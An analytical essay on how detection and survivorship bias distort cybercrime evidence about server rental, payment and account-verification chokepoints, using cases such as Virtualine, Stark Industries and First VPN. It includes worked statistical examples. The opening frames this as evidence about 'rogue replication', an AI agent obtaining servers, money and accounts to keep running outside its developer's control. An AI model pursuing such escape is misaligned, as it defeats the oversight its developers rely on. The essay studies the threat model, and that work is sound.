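# Detection and survivorship bias in cybercrime evidence about compute and payment chokepoints

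## What is a chokepoint, and what would make it porous?

In the study of cybercrime, a chokepoint is a service that an actor must use and whose operator can refuse or cut off that actor. Hosting is the usual example. Someone who runs a phishing page, a fake site that collects passwords, needs a server, an account with the company that rents it out, and a way to pay the rent, and each supplier can refuse. Police forces, security companies and academics have documented at length how criminals get what they need anyway, but most of what they know comes from cases that somebody noticed.

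Some writers on AI infer from those cases that if the controls fail against criminals, they might also fail against an autonomous AI agent, meaning a program that carries out long tasks without a person approving each step. Criminals routinely rent servers, open accounts and move money past controls that exist to stop them. An agent that tried to keep itself running outside its developer's control would need the same services, because it would need a machine to run on, money to pay for the machine, and accounts in a name that companies accept. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, calls this scenario rogue replication.

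### Server rental, payment and account verification

Hosting companies, cloud firms and data centres rent out servers. They can turn a customer away at sign-up, or later suspend the machine or end the lease. Internet service providers sell them the connection to the rest of the network. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis et al., 2011), a study of the spam trade, pointed out that these providers can disconnect a client who breaks their terms or draws complaints.

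Bulletproof hosting is server rental that knowingly permits abuse or ignores complaints about it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *“Bulletproof” hosting providers* (2025) dismisses the word "bulletproof" as pure marketing, since these hosts are as open to disruption as any others. In many cases they lease servers and network addresses from legitimate firms and rent them on to criminals, and the legitimate firms may not know. The control that matters can therefore be the legitimate firm's check on the bulletproof host, because the host does no real check on its own customers.

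Payment has more operators. A card payment runs through the buyer's bank, the seller's bank, a card network such as Visa, and often a payment processor that connects the seller to the rest. The seller's bank or the processor can refuse to take the seller on, and the network can fine or expel a bank. Cryptocurrency removes some of these companies from the path. Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (2026) reports that Virtualine, whose domain the FBI seized in October 2026, took bitcoin at "unhosted" addresses, which their owner controls directly, and labelled the option "NO-AML", for no anti-money-laundering checks. No company runs such an address and could decline a transfer to it, but an exchange can still refuse to turn the coins into ordinary money later.

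Account verification is a company's check on who is opening an account. It usually comes before the other two controls, since hosts and banks want to know something about customers before serving them. The company can refuse to open the account, or close it if the details turn out to be false. *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partners in the US and five other countries, lists possible checks for internet providers, such as proof of identity, company details and a one-cent payment to confirm a bank account. It also advises having customers send a verification code to the provider, because bulletproof hosts cycle through email addresses and phone numbers that can receive messages but can't send them.

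How much a provider's refusal hurts a criminal business depends on the alternatives. Levchenko and colleagues looked for bottlenecks in the spam business, meaning stages with few alternatives and, ideally, high switching costs. They gathered almost a billion web addresses from spam that arrived between August and October 2010, traced the shops behind them, and placed more than 100 orders to find out which banks received the payments. Three banks handled payment for over 95% of the goods on offer. Hosting looked concentrated too, since one Romanian company ran over 10% of the web servers, but a spammer who lost a host could replace it cheaply and on demand from thousands of hosting firms and millions of hijacked computers. Getting a new merchant account meant dealing with a bank, a card network and a processor, and then waiting. These figures describe only the spam trade of 2010. Hosting and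 payment were both chokepoints in the sense that operators could refuse service, but only payment was hard to replace.

### Four meanings of evasion

A claim that someone evaded a control can mean four things. They may have passed the entry check and been accepted by a company that would otherwise have refused them. They may have gone unnoticed, so that nobody linked their server or account to abuse. They may have stayed online after a complaint. Or they may have escaped punishment, with no arrest, fine or frozen assets.

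First VPN Service did well on some of these and badly on others. It sold virtual private network connections, which hide where a user's traffic comes from. Ransomware gangs were among its main customers, according to *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans*, the US Treasury Department's July 2026 statement announcing sanctions on the service. The Treasury alleges that its administrator, Dmytro Rashevskyi, got through the entry check by using false identities to buy infrastructure from companies that might otherwise have refused him because of abuse complaints.

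He made no effort to hide the business. The service had advertised on criminal forums since 2014, with a promise not to cooperate with investigators. Europol, the EU's police agency, said the service appeared "in almost every major cybercrime investigation" the agency had supported in recent years, according to a news story reposted on SoylentNews. The same story dates the start of the police investigation to 2021, but the service stayed online until May 2026.

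Punishment came late, and its extent is a little unclear. In *The US just sanctioned a VPN for the first time*, Thubron reported that investigators took down 33 servers, closed the service's domains and searched a residence in Ukraine. He added that the later sanctions froze any property under US control. According to the SoylentNews story, police also arrested Rashevskyi, but Thubron does not mention an arrest.

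So the case is decent evidence that a false name can defeat a sign-up check, if the Treasury is right about the facts. It is also evidence that a host can outlast complaints for years, but it is evidence against the idea that a criminal business can run undetected. A petty fraudster who rents one server with a stolen card, loses it the same evening and never hears from the police would have roughly the opposite record.

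### Porosity as a rate, a time or a cost

Porosity is how easily people get through a chokepoint meant to stop them. It can be measured as a pass rate, a survival time or a cost. Each is a ratio, so calculating it requires both a numerator and a denominator.

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | Abusive attempts that got through the check | All abusive attempts, including those the operator refused |
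| Average survival time | Total days that abusive servers or accounts stayed in service | All abusive servers or accounts that went into service, including those that lasted an hour and those that nobody ever noticed |
| Cost per success | Money and time spent on all attempts, failures included | Attempts that succeeded |

The denominator of a pass rate is usually hard to find. The Treasury named two false identities that Rashevskyi used, but that doesn't give a pass rate without a count of the applications that hosts rejected. Counts of failures have the same problem. Help Net Security reported that Silent Push, a threat intelligence company, counted 50 bulletproof hosts that had lost their network identifiers, but the number is hard to interpret without knowing how many kept theirs.

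A pass rate must also be defined as either per attempt or per actor. Here, "pass rate" without a qualifier means the rate per attempt. The rate per actor is usually higher because people try again. Suppose a host stops 80% of abusive applications. Someone who applies ten times, with the same independent odds each time, has a probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, of getting at least one server. That probability would be lower if the host recognised returning applicants.

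Measuring survival time requires a start, an end, and a decision about what is surviving. Stark Industries, a hosting company founded two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, became a major source of attacks on European targets. KrebsOnSecurity's *Netherlands Seizes 800 Servers, Arrests 2 for Aiding Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that news of planned EU sanctions against the people behind the company leaked almost two weeks early, and that the network moved to a new entity under Dutch control during that time. The sanctions took effect on 20 May 2025, according to the Dutch investigators' account in Help Net Security's *Authorities seize 800 servers used for cyberattacks and disinformation* (2026). Investigators arrested two men on 18 May 2026 on suspicion of breaking sanctions law and seized more than 800 servers. The infrastructure therefore lasted about a year longer than the company,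 so the survival time depends on which of the two is measured.

The time it took to disrupt Virtualine can be measured in several ways. Cybernews reported in *International crackdown takes bulletproof hosting provider offline* that Dutch police allege it had served criminals since 2022, about four years before the seizure. Police and child-protection groups began warning it about child abuse material on a forum it hosted in January 2026, about nine months before the seizure. Parts of the wider network were still reachable afterwards, and within hours the operators posted a letter claiming that they could rebrand in a day or less. Since March they had also offered, as a paid extra, to move a customer to another shell company after an official police request and switch the server back on, so the server could stay online after the company name it started under was dropped.

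When a block works only for a while, the time, labour and money needed to get around it are a better measure than the pass rate. A network defender can refuse all traffic from a bulletproof host by its autonomous system number, which identifies the network it belongs to. CISA and its partners warned that the host can get a new number within two to five business days and then move its addresses across. The block delays the host by a few days and adds some labour. A check can also have a low pass rate and still be inexpensive to beat. If it stops 95% of fake applications and each application costs ten cents to make, an account costs two dollars on average.

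### What crime records leave out

These numbers have to come from records, and records of crime have gaps. The dark figure is the crime missing from a given record because nobody noticed it, reported it or wrote it down. Suppose a thief rents a server with a stolen card number, and the cardholder gets a refund from her bank but never calls the police. The theft is then part of the dark figure of the police statistics, even though the bank has it on file. Cobb (2020), in *Advancing Accurate and Objective Cybercrime Metrics*, concluded that no country can claim trusted, comprehensive figures on the scale of cybercrime over time. He blamed long neglect of crime measurement in general, including for offline crime.

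Detection bias arises when cases enter a record because somebody noticed them, and the noticed cases differ from the rest. A record of only one case in ten can still be representative if those cases came to light purely by chance. Levchenko and colleagues encountered detection bias in their spam data. They kept captive copies of several botnets, networks of hijacked computers that send spam, and these gave them a great deal of mail from a few senders. Shops that advertised through those botnets would have looked bigger than they were, so the researchers left the botnet data out when they estimated how much of the spam led to each shop.

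Survivorship bias arises when a sample holds only cases that passed an earlier filter or lasted long enough to be seen. The standard example is the statistician Abraham Wald's work on American bombers in the Second World War. In the popular story, officers wanted to armour the places where returning planes had the most holes, and Wald told them to armour the engines, because planes hit there hadn't come back. The core of this story holds up, since W. Allen Wallis, who worked in the same wartime research group, later wrote that the military had leaned towards protecting the parts with the most hits and that Wald had reasoned from the missing planes. Casselman's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* found very little evidence for the dramatic parts. Wald's surviving memoranda, which the Center for Naval Analyses reprinted as Wald (1980), *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of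 Survivors*, are technical, and by Casselman's account they contain no advice about what the military should do.

Casselman goes through one of the calculations, in which 400 planes fly a mission and 380 return, 320 with no hits and 60 with between one and five. If enemy fire brought down all 20 missing planes, then 80 planes were hit and a quarter of them were lost. Counting only the 60 that returned with hits would make a hit look harmless, because all of those planes survived.

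Wald could also estimate the danger of a single hit. Let q be the chance of surviving one, and assume it is the same for every hit. Of the planes that would have taken two hits in all, only a share q² return, so dividing the observed share by q² puts the missing planes back. Doing this for each number of hits, and requiring the total to equal the 20% of planes that took any hit, gives

0.080/q + 0.050/q² + 0.010/q³ + 0.005/q⁴ + 0.005/q⁵ = 0.20

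The solution is q ≈ 0.85, which means that each hit had about a 15% chance of bringing the plane down. This answer depends on the assumptions about enemy fire and equal hits, and on Wald knowing that 400 planes had taken off. When Dutch police seized Virtualine's servers, they obtained data on more than 3,000 customers, as TechRadar reported in *FBI leads action to shut down Virtualine bulletproof service*, but there is no matching count of the people whom other hosts turned away.

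## Why can one crime record fit very different evasion rates?

A list of criminals' servers doesn't show how many applicants hosts turned away, and usually nobody knows how many other servers went unnoticed. A short formula shows how much these two missing numbers matter. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrations, not estimates of any real control, and any real count is given with its publisher's name.

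Let A be the number of abusive attempts to get past a check, such as applications for servers with stolen cards. A share p of them passes (the pass rate), and somebody later notices and records a share d of those that passed (the detection rate). The number of cases in the record is then

R = A × p × d

Two very different checks can produce the same R.

| Illustration | Tight check | Loose check |
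|---|---|---|
| Attempts (A) | 100,000 | 2,500 |
| Pass rate (p) | 0.2% | 80% |
| Attempts blocked | 99,800 | 500 |
| Attempts that passed | 200 | 2,000 |
| Detection rate (d) | 50% | 5% |
| Cases in the record (R) | 100 | 100 |

An analyst could learn a lot from the 100 cases about how these criminals work, but couldn't tell whether the check stops one attempt in five or 499 in 500. A record of 10,000 such cases wouldn't help, because infinitely many combinations of A, p and d multiply to 10,000, just as they do to 100. Statisticians say that p is not identified, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would fit more than one value of p.

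Comparisons over time have the same weakness. *Surveying Residential Burglaries* (Brame, Turner and Paternoster, 2012) examines police counts from ten cities in North Carolina. Charlotte's police recorded 7,305 home burglaries in 2010 and 6,352 in 2011, a fall of 13%. But in a national survey, the share of burglaries that victims reported to the police also fell over the same period, from about 59% to 52%. If people in Charlotte reported at the national rate, the number of burglaries there may hardly have changed. The estimates are roughly 11,700 to 13,400 for 2010 and 11,500 to 13,200 for 2011, after allowing for the survey's margin of error and a small undercount in the police figures.

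Separating the factors requires information from outside the record. *Estimating Dark Figures of Crime* (Bellert, Günster and Kozbur, 2026) starts from a similar product, in which an incident enters the record only if a crime happens and somebody reports or detects it. The paper looks for one outside event that changes the amount of crime without affecting reporting, and another that does the reverse. Its candidates for the first include the Covid lockdown, when many people worked from home. A new legal duty to report breaches could serve as the second.

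Bellert and her co-authors applied the method to cybercrime against companies in two Swiss cantons. Police records showed incidents at 0.03% of companies a month in St Gallen and 0.01% in Zug, while the estimated true rates were 9.8% to 17.9% and 2.4% to 10.8%. These preliminary estimates are hundreds of times the recorded rates, and they depend heavily on which outside events are used. A reporting law, for example, might also push companies to improve their security, which would change the amount of crime and violate the assumption that the law affects only reporting. The researchers ran a statistical check for such cross-effects, but they acknowledge that nobody can test the assumption directly, because nobody observes crime and reporting separately.

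### Errors in opposite directions

Leaving out undetected successes makes a control look tighter than it is. If the operator of the loose check in the table publishes its 500 refusals beside the 100 recorded cases, a reader who divides 100 by 600 gets a pass rate of 17%. The true rate is 80%, because another 1,900 attempts got through undetected.

A control looks looser than it is when the record leaves out blocked attempts. With the tight check, investigators have 100 cases of criminals who got a server and no record of the 99,800 attempts that failed. Someone who reads only those cases might conclude that anybody can get a server, although only one attempt in 500 succeeded.

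A typical takedown report leaves out both groups. The errors could partly cancel, or one could be much larger than the other, and readers can't tell which from the report alone.

### What a count of blocked attempts adds

Suppose the operator does count the attempts it blocked, and call that number B. The number of successes is R/d, so the total number of attempts is R/d + B, and the pass rate is

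p = R / (R + d × B)

Calculating p no longer requires A, but it still requires d, the share of successes that investigators catch. With 100 recorded cases and 500 blocked attempts, p is 17% if investigators catch every success, 29% if they catch half, 80% if they catch one in twenty and 95% if they catch one in a hundred. Since d can't exceed 100%, p must be at least R/(R + B), which is 17% here.

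Some companies publish both numbers. According to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026), the company rejected 1.1 billion fraudulent attempts to create customer accounts in 2025 and deactivated 40.4 million accounts for fraud and abuse. If we treat the deactivated accounts as the recorded successes, the pass rate was at least about 3.5%. For the developer accounts needed to sell apps, Apple rejected 138,000 enrolments and terminated 193,000 accounts, so the same calculation gives a pass rate of at least 58%.

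These floors are rough because the calculation treats every account Apple closed in 2025 as opened that year and abusive from the start. Some may have been years old, and others may have had honest owners who later turned to fraud or lost the account to a thief. Accounts of either kind would make the floor too high. Honest people whom Apple turned away by mistake inflate B, which makes the floor too low.

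Records of payment fraud come closer to a complete count. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, covers unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal makes a payment without the account holder's approval. Banks stopped £1.68 billion of it in 2025 and failed to stop £703 million, so criminals obtained about 30% of the money they tried to take. Detection is probably high, because victims can see the payments on their statements and, for cards at least, banks refund almost all of them. When a criminal rents a server, there is often no victim who would know which host to complain to.

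Even so, 30% is a share of money, not attempts. If a criminal fails at one £700 purchase and succeeds at three £100 purchases, the bank has stopped 70% of the money but only 25% of the attempts. UK Finance doesn't class failed attempts as confirmed cases, so a reader can't use its figure to work out the share of attempts that succeed.

### One attempt or a hundred

A check that lets through only 2% of attempts will still admit most actors who retry enough times. An actor who makes 100 independent attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, of succeeding at least once. A host estimating how many bad accounts it will have to clean up needs the rate per attempt, but someone asking whether a determined actor can get a server needs the rate per actor.

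Published counts rarely support an evasion rate per criminal. Apple counts account creations and mentions bot networks that create fake accounts, so a fairly small number of people could be behind the 1.1 billion it rejected. UK Finance counts each defrauded card or account separately, even when two belong to the same person, and doesn't link frauds committed by the same criminal.

The 87% also assumes that attempts are independent, which is seldom realistic because tries by the same actor share a device, a payment method, a network address and a level of skill. Suppose that 2% of actors have a forged document that always works and the other 98% have one that never does. The pass rate per attempt is still 2%, but after 100 tries each, only 2% of actors have succeeded. Suppose instead that every actor fails 98 times, learns what the check looks for and passes on the last two tries. The pass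 rate per attempt is again 2%, but every actor gets in. A 2% pass rate per attempt is therefore compatible with anywhere from 2% to 100% of actors getting in.

The defender's response also matters, since a host may recognise a returning applicant or relax its checks for an existing customer. Bellert and colleagues model a similar effect among victims, in which an earlier recorded incident can change both the chance of another crime and the chance that it enters the record, for instance because the company takes precautions after the first one.

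Repetition also raises an actor's chance of being detected. If an actor gets 40 servers and each has an independent 5% chance of detection, the chance that investigators notice at least one is about 87%. The actor will probably be recorded even though most of their servers are not. A list of known actors will therefore tend to over-represent those who operate at scale, even when the list of known incidents is very incomplete. Independence is doubtful here too. *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (2023) notes that arrest outcomes become correlated when the same offender is behind several incidents, and one arrest may well uncover the rest of that person's servers.

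### Why long-running abuse dominates the record

Time gives investigators more chances. Suppose they face a constant daily probability of noticing a given piece of abuse, and call this risk h. The probability that they notice abuse that would otherwise last T days is

1 − exp(−h × T)

At a detection rate h of 2% a day, investigators catch about 10% of operations planned to last five days and 70% of those planned to last 60. If criminals start 1,000 operations of each length, the record will contain about 95 short ones and 699 long ones. Short operations are half of the total but only 12% of the record. The average planned length is 32.5 days for all operations and about 53 days for recorded ones.

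The bias is even stronger for an investigator who looks at everything online on a single day. If criminals start equal numbers of five-day and 60-day operations every day, and nobody shuts any of them down early, 12 long ones will be running for each short one.

So a record full of servers that lasted for months is weak evidence that criminals usually need servers for months. Many may finish within a week and leave by choice. Recorded lifetimes can also be shorter than criminals intended, because detection often ends the operation. In the example, investigators who catch a planned 60-day operation find it after about 24 days on average. An analyst who treats those 24 days as the natural lifetime of such operations would underestimate it by more than half.

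A constant h is convenient to assume, but often a poor assumption. A stolen card might expose a server within hours, after which nothing suspicious happens for weeks, or complaints might build up slowly until somebody acts. Economists have had similar trouble with cartels, in which companies secretly agree on prices. Bellert and colleagues describe a study by Bryant and Eckard, who used the duration of US cartels to estimate that the authorities had a 13% to 17% chance of detecting one in a given year. Their sample included only cartels that the authorities eventually caught, so the rate for all cartels could be much lower.

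Late discovery also makes recent years look better than they were. UK Finance warns that people can take years to realise that an investment or romance was a scam, so many cases that banks logged in 2025 probably began earlier. By the same reasoning, some scams that began in 2025 aren't in any record yet.

### Careless and careful offenders

A single value of d hides differences in skill. Suppose 900 careless actors and 100 careful ones get past a check. Investigators then detect half of the careless actors and 2% of the careful ones, so the record contains 450 careless actors and two careful ones. Careful actors are a tenth of those who got past the check but fewer than one in 200 of the recorded cases.

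A profile of the typical offender drawn from this record would describe the careless group almost perfectly. It might feature people who reuse email addresses, pay with stolen cards that soon stop working and boast on forums. Even if every detail were accurate, the profile would be a poor guide to the 548 actors who escaped notice, 98 of whom are careful. Investigators who used it to decide where to look would find more careless offenders, which would seem to confirm the profile.

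Knowing the average detection rate would give the right total number of actors, but not the right mix of careless and careful ones. In the example, the average rate is 45.2%, and dividing the 452 recorded actors by 0.452 correctly gives 1,000. But scaling up both groups by the same factor gives about 996 careless actors and four careful ones, which keeps the wrong proportions from the record.

Trends in the record can mislead in the same way. If the number of careful actors rose from 100 to 1,000, the total number of actors would nearly double, from 1,000 to 1,900. The record would grow only from 452 to 470, a 4% rise that most people would put down to chance. In the original example, only two recorded cases bear on whether skilled actors can get past a control, and the actors in those cases may have made unusual mistakes.

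### A range instead of one figure

The economist Charles Manski argued that researchers should first work out what the data imply without any assumptions about the missing cases, rather than pick plausible values for the missing numbers and report a single estimate. The result is usually a range, and researchers can then see how much it shrinks as they add assumptions. This approach is called partial identification (Manski 2003, *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*).

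Suppose a host has 100 customers, investigates 60 of them at random, and finds that 18 are abusive. Without further assumptions, the abusive share of all 100 could be anywhere from 18%, if none of the other 40 are abusive, to 58%, if all of them are. If the host assumes that the other 40 are abusive at the same rate as the 60, the estimate is 30%. That assumption is reasonable because the 60 were chosen at random. It would be much harder to defend if the host had investigated only customers who drew complaints.

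Manski calls the trade-off between strong assumptions and believable conclusions the Law of Decreasing Credibility. The stronger the assumptions, the less credible the inference.

*Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) applied the method early in the pandemic, when few people were tested and most of those had symptoms. Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population by 6 April 2020, so without assumptions about everyone else, the infection rate could have been almost anything. Manski and Molinari then assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, and that between 10% and 40% of negative results were wrong, which narrowed the range to between 0.1% and 51.7%. That range is still very wide, but the method gave a more useful result for Italy. The death rate among confirmed cases there was 12.5%, while the upper bound for all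 infected people was 8.6%, so the confirmed-case figure overstated the death rate among all infected people even at the top of the range.

Fé (2024) also applied the method to crime statistics in *Partial identification of the dark figure of crime*. Using the Crime Survey for England and Wales, Fé found that the dark figure could be anywhere from zero to 77% under the weakest assumptions and between 35% and 41% under the strongest. Fé considers 31% to 51% the credible range, allowing for a reporting error of 25% in the survey and assuming that nobody falsely claims to be a victim.

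Bounding the pass rate requires some limit on how much is missing from the record. *Changes-in-Changes for Ordered Choice Models with Underreporting* (2024) shows that, in comparisons of groups over time, the bounds become uninformative if under-reporting has no limit. R alone is similarly uninformative, because it is consistent with any pass rate above zero.

A second count and a few assumptions can narrow the range of possible evasion rates, as Apple's customer accounts show. If we accept Apple's numbers and ignore timing problems, the 2025 pass rate was between 3.5% and almost 100%. Assuming that Apple eventually catches at least a tenth of the bad accounts lowers the top of the range to 27%. Assuming that it catches between a quarter and three quarters gives about 5% to 13%. These detection rates are illustrative. Better-founded limits could come from comparing a seized hosting database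 with outside records, or from capture-recapture, which uses the overlap between incomplete lists.

A change in the pass rate between years can be easier to establish than the rate in either year. Apple's *The App Store prevented more than $9 billion in fraudulent transactions* (2025) gives 711 million rejected account creations and nearly 129 million deactivations for 2024. If Apple caught at least a tenth of the bad accounts that passed sign-up, the pass rate was between 15% and 64% that year and between 3.5% and 27% in 2025. These ranges overlap, so that assumption alone doesn't show whether the sign-up check improved. But if the detection rate was the same in both years, the pass rate fell, whatever the detection rate was. For the pass rate to have stayed level, detection would have had to drop sharply, to about a fifth of its 2024 rate. However, a one-off clearance of old accounts in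 2024 could produce the same numbers without any change in the check.

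## Which abuse ends up in arrests, takedowns and vendor reports?

The detection rate is a single number in the formula, but it depends on decisions by several people, so arrests, blocklists and company reports leave out different abuse. Suppose a fraudster rents a server with a stolen card and puts a fake bank login page on it. The case leads to an arrest only if a victim notices and reports it, the police take it on, and they find a suspect they can reach. The page gets onto a blocklist if someone spots it while it is online, even if nobody learns who was behind it. A security company describes it in a public report only if an analyst comes across it and the company thinks it is worth publishing.

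### From an offence to a charge

Official figures for England and Wales cover most of the steps between an offence and a charge. The table's estimates of how much crime took place come from a household survey, which the Office for National Statistics (ONS) reported in *Fraud and computer misuse in England and Wales* (2026). The other rows come from the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025* (2025). Computer misuse mostly means hacking and viruses.

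| Year to March 2025 | Fraud | Computer misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents, estimated from the survey | 4.2 million | 692,000 |
| Recorded offences | 1,225,778 | 55,576 |
| Offences referred to a police force | 50,715 | 2,202 |
| Offences that led to a charge or court summons | 5,530 | 61 |

That is about one charge for every 760 frauds and one for every 11,300 incidents of computer misuse. Both ratios are rough, because the survey leaves out crimes against businesses and some of the charges relate to offences from earlier years. London's Metropolitan Police also had trouble submitting its data, so the number of charges may rise when the Home Office revises it.

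There is no newer official ratio. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) omits fraud and computer misuse because the police were moving to a new reporting system. The survey continued, and ONS's *Crime in England and Wales* (2026) estimated 4.5 million fraud incidents in the year to March 2026, not a statistically significant change.

Many cases go unreported because the victim has little reason to report them. ONS estimated that 3 million of the 4.2 million frauds caused a loss and that victims got all their money back in 2.1 million of those. In the other 900,000 or so, the victim did not fully recover the loss. Willingness to report also depends on the type of crime. *Estimating the costs of consumer-facing cybercrime* (Riek, Böhme and colleagues, 2016) cites an EU survey in which 79% of consumers said they would report bank or card fraud, but only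 37% said they would report a break-in to their email or social media account.

Companies also filter cases. About three quarters of the recorded frauds came from two industry bodies, Cifas and UK Finance, which passed on only some of the cases their members knew about.

The National Fraud Intelligence Bureau, which collected the reports, then screened out those without a viable line of enquiry. It referred only about 4% of recorded fraud offences to a police force, and about the same share of computer misuse offences. *Dark Figure of Cybercrime* argues that law enforcement generally concentrates on "convenient" cybercrime that is easier to investigate and prosecute. The bureau's screening makes this an explicit policy in England and Wales, and a reasonable one given the workload. The law firm Forbes Solicitors counted 448 fraud and computer misuse offences for each full-time member of the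 specialist police teams, according to IT Brief UK's *Cyber crime surges faster than police staffing in England* (2026).

Even after this screening, police often fail to find anyone to charge. They closed 68% of computer misuse cases because they had identified no suspect, compared with 29% of fraud cases. A fraudster who gets stolen goods delivered to a house gives the police an address to visit. If he rents a foreign server under a false name, they may have to request records from a foreign company, and those records may contain only the false name.

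Jurisdiction further limits who is arrested, because police can usually make arrests only in their own country or one that cooperates. The Stark Industries arrests followed the network's move to Dutch control, and the suspected offence was breaking sanctions law, which is probably easier to prove than involvement in attacks that customers launched from the servers. In the Virtualine case, police could reach the servers, but the operators were still free to post a letter promising to rebrand. Arrest records therefore tend to overrepresent offenders who live within reach of the police and leave evidence that a small team can follow up.

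Changes in arrest and charge figures can also have little to do with changes in crime. Fraud referrals doubled in the year to March 2025 while recorded fraud rose by 1%, and the Metropolitan Police alone accounted for 89% of the increase in referrals. For computer misuse, the apparent trend depended on the measure used. The survey estimate fell by 32% and recorded offences rose by 36%, while referrals fell by 35% and charges by 59%.

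The Ministry of Justice told Parliament that no offence in legislation is specifically defined as "cyber crime" (Parallel Parliament, *Cybercrime*, 2025). A hacker who steals money might be charged with fraud, which would make computer misuse look even less likely to lead to court than it is. But charges are rare for fraud too. They amounted to less than 0.5% of recorded frauds, whereas 6.3% of other offences with a victim had led to a charge by the end of the year.

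One charge per 760 frauds is a rate per offence. Someone who committed 100 frauds, each with an independent 1 in 760 chance of a charge, would have about a 12% chance of being charged at least once.

### Abuse feeds and takedowns

An abuse feed is a running list of domains, servers or web addresses seen in malicious use. Criminals have to show a phishing page to strangers to make money from it, so one of those strangers may well report it. Strangers don't see a server that only stores stolen files, and outsiders may have no sign that anything is wrong with it. Researchers can use seized databases, such as the one from the bulletproof host MaxiDed, to check how many servers the feeds missed.

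A listing doesn't take the page offline. The host, the domain registrar or the police must decide to act, and they have good reason to start with whatever draws the most complaints. First VPN Service and Virtualine had both drawn police attention well before their takedowns. A small host that causes little trouble is less likely to justify an international operation, so takedowns are probably a better guide to large and notorious services than to typical ones.

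People often use feeds to judge hosts or whole countries. In 2013 the security company McAfee ranked the Netherlands third in the world for hosting servers that control botnets. A leading news organisation called the country a paradise for cybercriminals, and the debate reached the national parliament. The Dutch hosting association replied that the ranking reflected the amount of hosting in the country and wasn't evidence of negligence or malice.

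Tajalizadehkhoob, Böhme and colleagues (2017), in *Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?*, tested how much of the difference between hosts comes from structural factors of this kind. They took about 131,000 domains that the Anti-Phishing Working Group, which collects phishing reports, listed in 2015 and traced them to hosting providers. Of the 45,358 providers in their full sample, at least half had no listed phishing domains, and one had 11,455.

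They then used a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, to predict each provider's number of phishing domains:

ln(λ) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + β₄x₄

Here λ is the expected number of phishing domains. The first three x's measure the provider's size, on a logarithmic scale, by the number of internet addresses assigned to it, the number of addresses that host websites, and the number of domains it hosts. The fourth is the percentage of its domains that share an address with at least ten others, which indicates how much the provider relies on cheap shared hosting. The β's are coefficients estimated from the data.

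These four factors explained 84% of the variation in phishing counts, measured by a pseudo-R² that is 0 for a model that predicts the same count for every provider and 1 for a perfect fit. The number of assigned addresses alone explained only 22%, partly because broadband companies hold many addresses but host few websites.

Raw counts are therefore a poor way to compare how vigilant hosts are. Suppose one host has a million domains and 500 phishing pages, and another has 10,000 domains and 20 phishing pages. The first host would look 25 times worse by count, although the second has four times as many phishing pages per domain.

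Dividing abuse counts by a single measure of provider size isn't a reliable fix either. In the model that used only assigned addresses, a provider with ten times as many addresses had about 3.3 times as many phishing domains. Dividing by the number of addresses would therefore make big providers appear to have unusually little phishing, even if they were no more careful than small ones.

The researchers then formed 105 pairs of providers that were as similar as possible on the four factors and gathered details that would have been too expensive to collect for every provider. Providers had more phishing if they hosted more popular websites or more sites that ran WordPress, a common target for hackers. They had less if they charged higher prices. Together with the other details, these differences explained 77% of the remaining variation.

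Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues take the 84% to imply that security efforts have only a minor effect on abuse counts. That seems too strong, because they never measured those efforts directly. If large hosts spend more on security, part of the benefit may appear in the model as an effect of size. The range of counts is also so wide that size can account for most of the variation even when vigilance matters. One host could let through twice as much abuse as another of the same size with little effect on the 84%. The study does show that a high count is weak evidence of negligence until someone has accounted for the host's size and type of business.

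The number of phishing pages reported at a host is a poor measure of how well it checks new customers. Phishing pages mostly sit on hacked websites, so the host may have accepted an honest customer whose site was hacked later. A host's vigilance can also lower or raise the count. Removing pages within minutes may keep them off the feeds, while searching for abuse and sharing the findings may add to the host's own total.

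### What security companies see and publish

Security companies sell threat intelligence, which includes reports on attackers and lists of indicators such as internet addresses, domains and the digital fingerprints of malicious files. They get some of it from products installed on customers' networks, so what they notice depends partly on who their customers are.

If each company saw most of what a hacking group did, two companies tracking the same group should have similar lists of its activity. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, tested this by comparing data from two market leaders. Outside researchers rarely get such data, because high-end subscriptions cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year and the licences forbid sharing. One of the authors got access as an intern at an organisation that subscribed to both.

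Both companies claimed to track 22 of the same groups between 2013 and 2018. On average, only 2.8% of the internet addresses, 4.0% of the domains and 2.5% of the file fingerprints for these groups appeared on both lists. The highest overlap was 21%, for one group's addresses. In a separate comparison of the two feeds over several months of 2018, the researchers found 44 shared indicators, which the second company listed more than a month after the first, on average. That average is uncertain because it is based on so few matches. Slow listing probably doesn't explain the low overlap, though, because the researchers treated indicators as valid for 360 days.

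Overlap with four free feeds was also very low, with less than 1% of either company's indicators appearing on any one of them. *Reading the Tea leaves* (2019) had already found significant limitations in a broad range of public and commercial feeds.

The small overlap between the two companies' lists suggests that one company's list is a poor guide to everything a group does, but it doesn't establish that both companies missed nearly everything. If they had drawn their indicators at random from the same pool, so little overlap would mean that the pool was far larger than the two lists combined. But they may have been watching different victims or regions, in which case each could have covered its own part fairly well. Differences in how they name groups could also affect the overlap, since the researchers could link only about 30% of all indicators to a group in their shared list of names.

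Later work suggests that people who look in a new place find different abuse. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman and Le Pochat studied a community that shared threat data during the Covid pandemic. Existing detection systems had already detected 58.4% of all the domains on the community's blocklist when the community listed them, but only 25.1% of the Covid-related ones. The study doesn't directly replicate the test of the two paid feeds, because it compares a community's list with existing systems.

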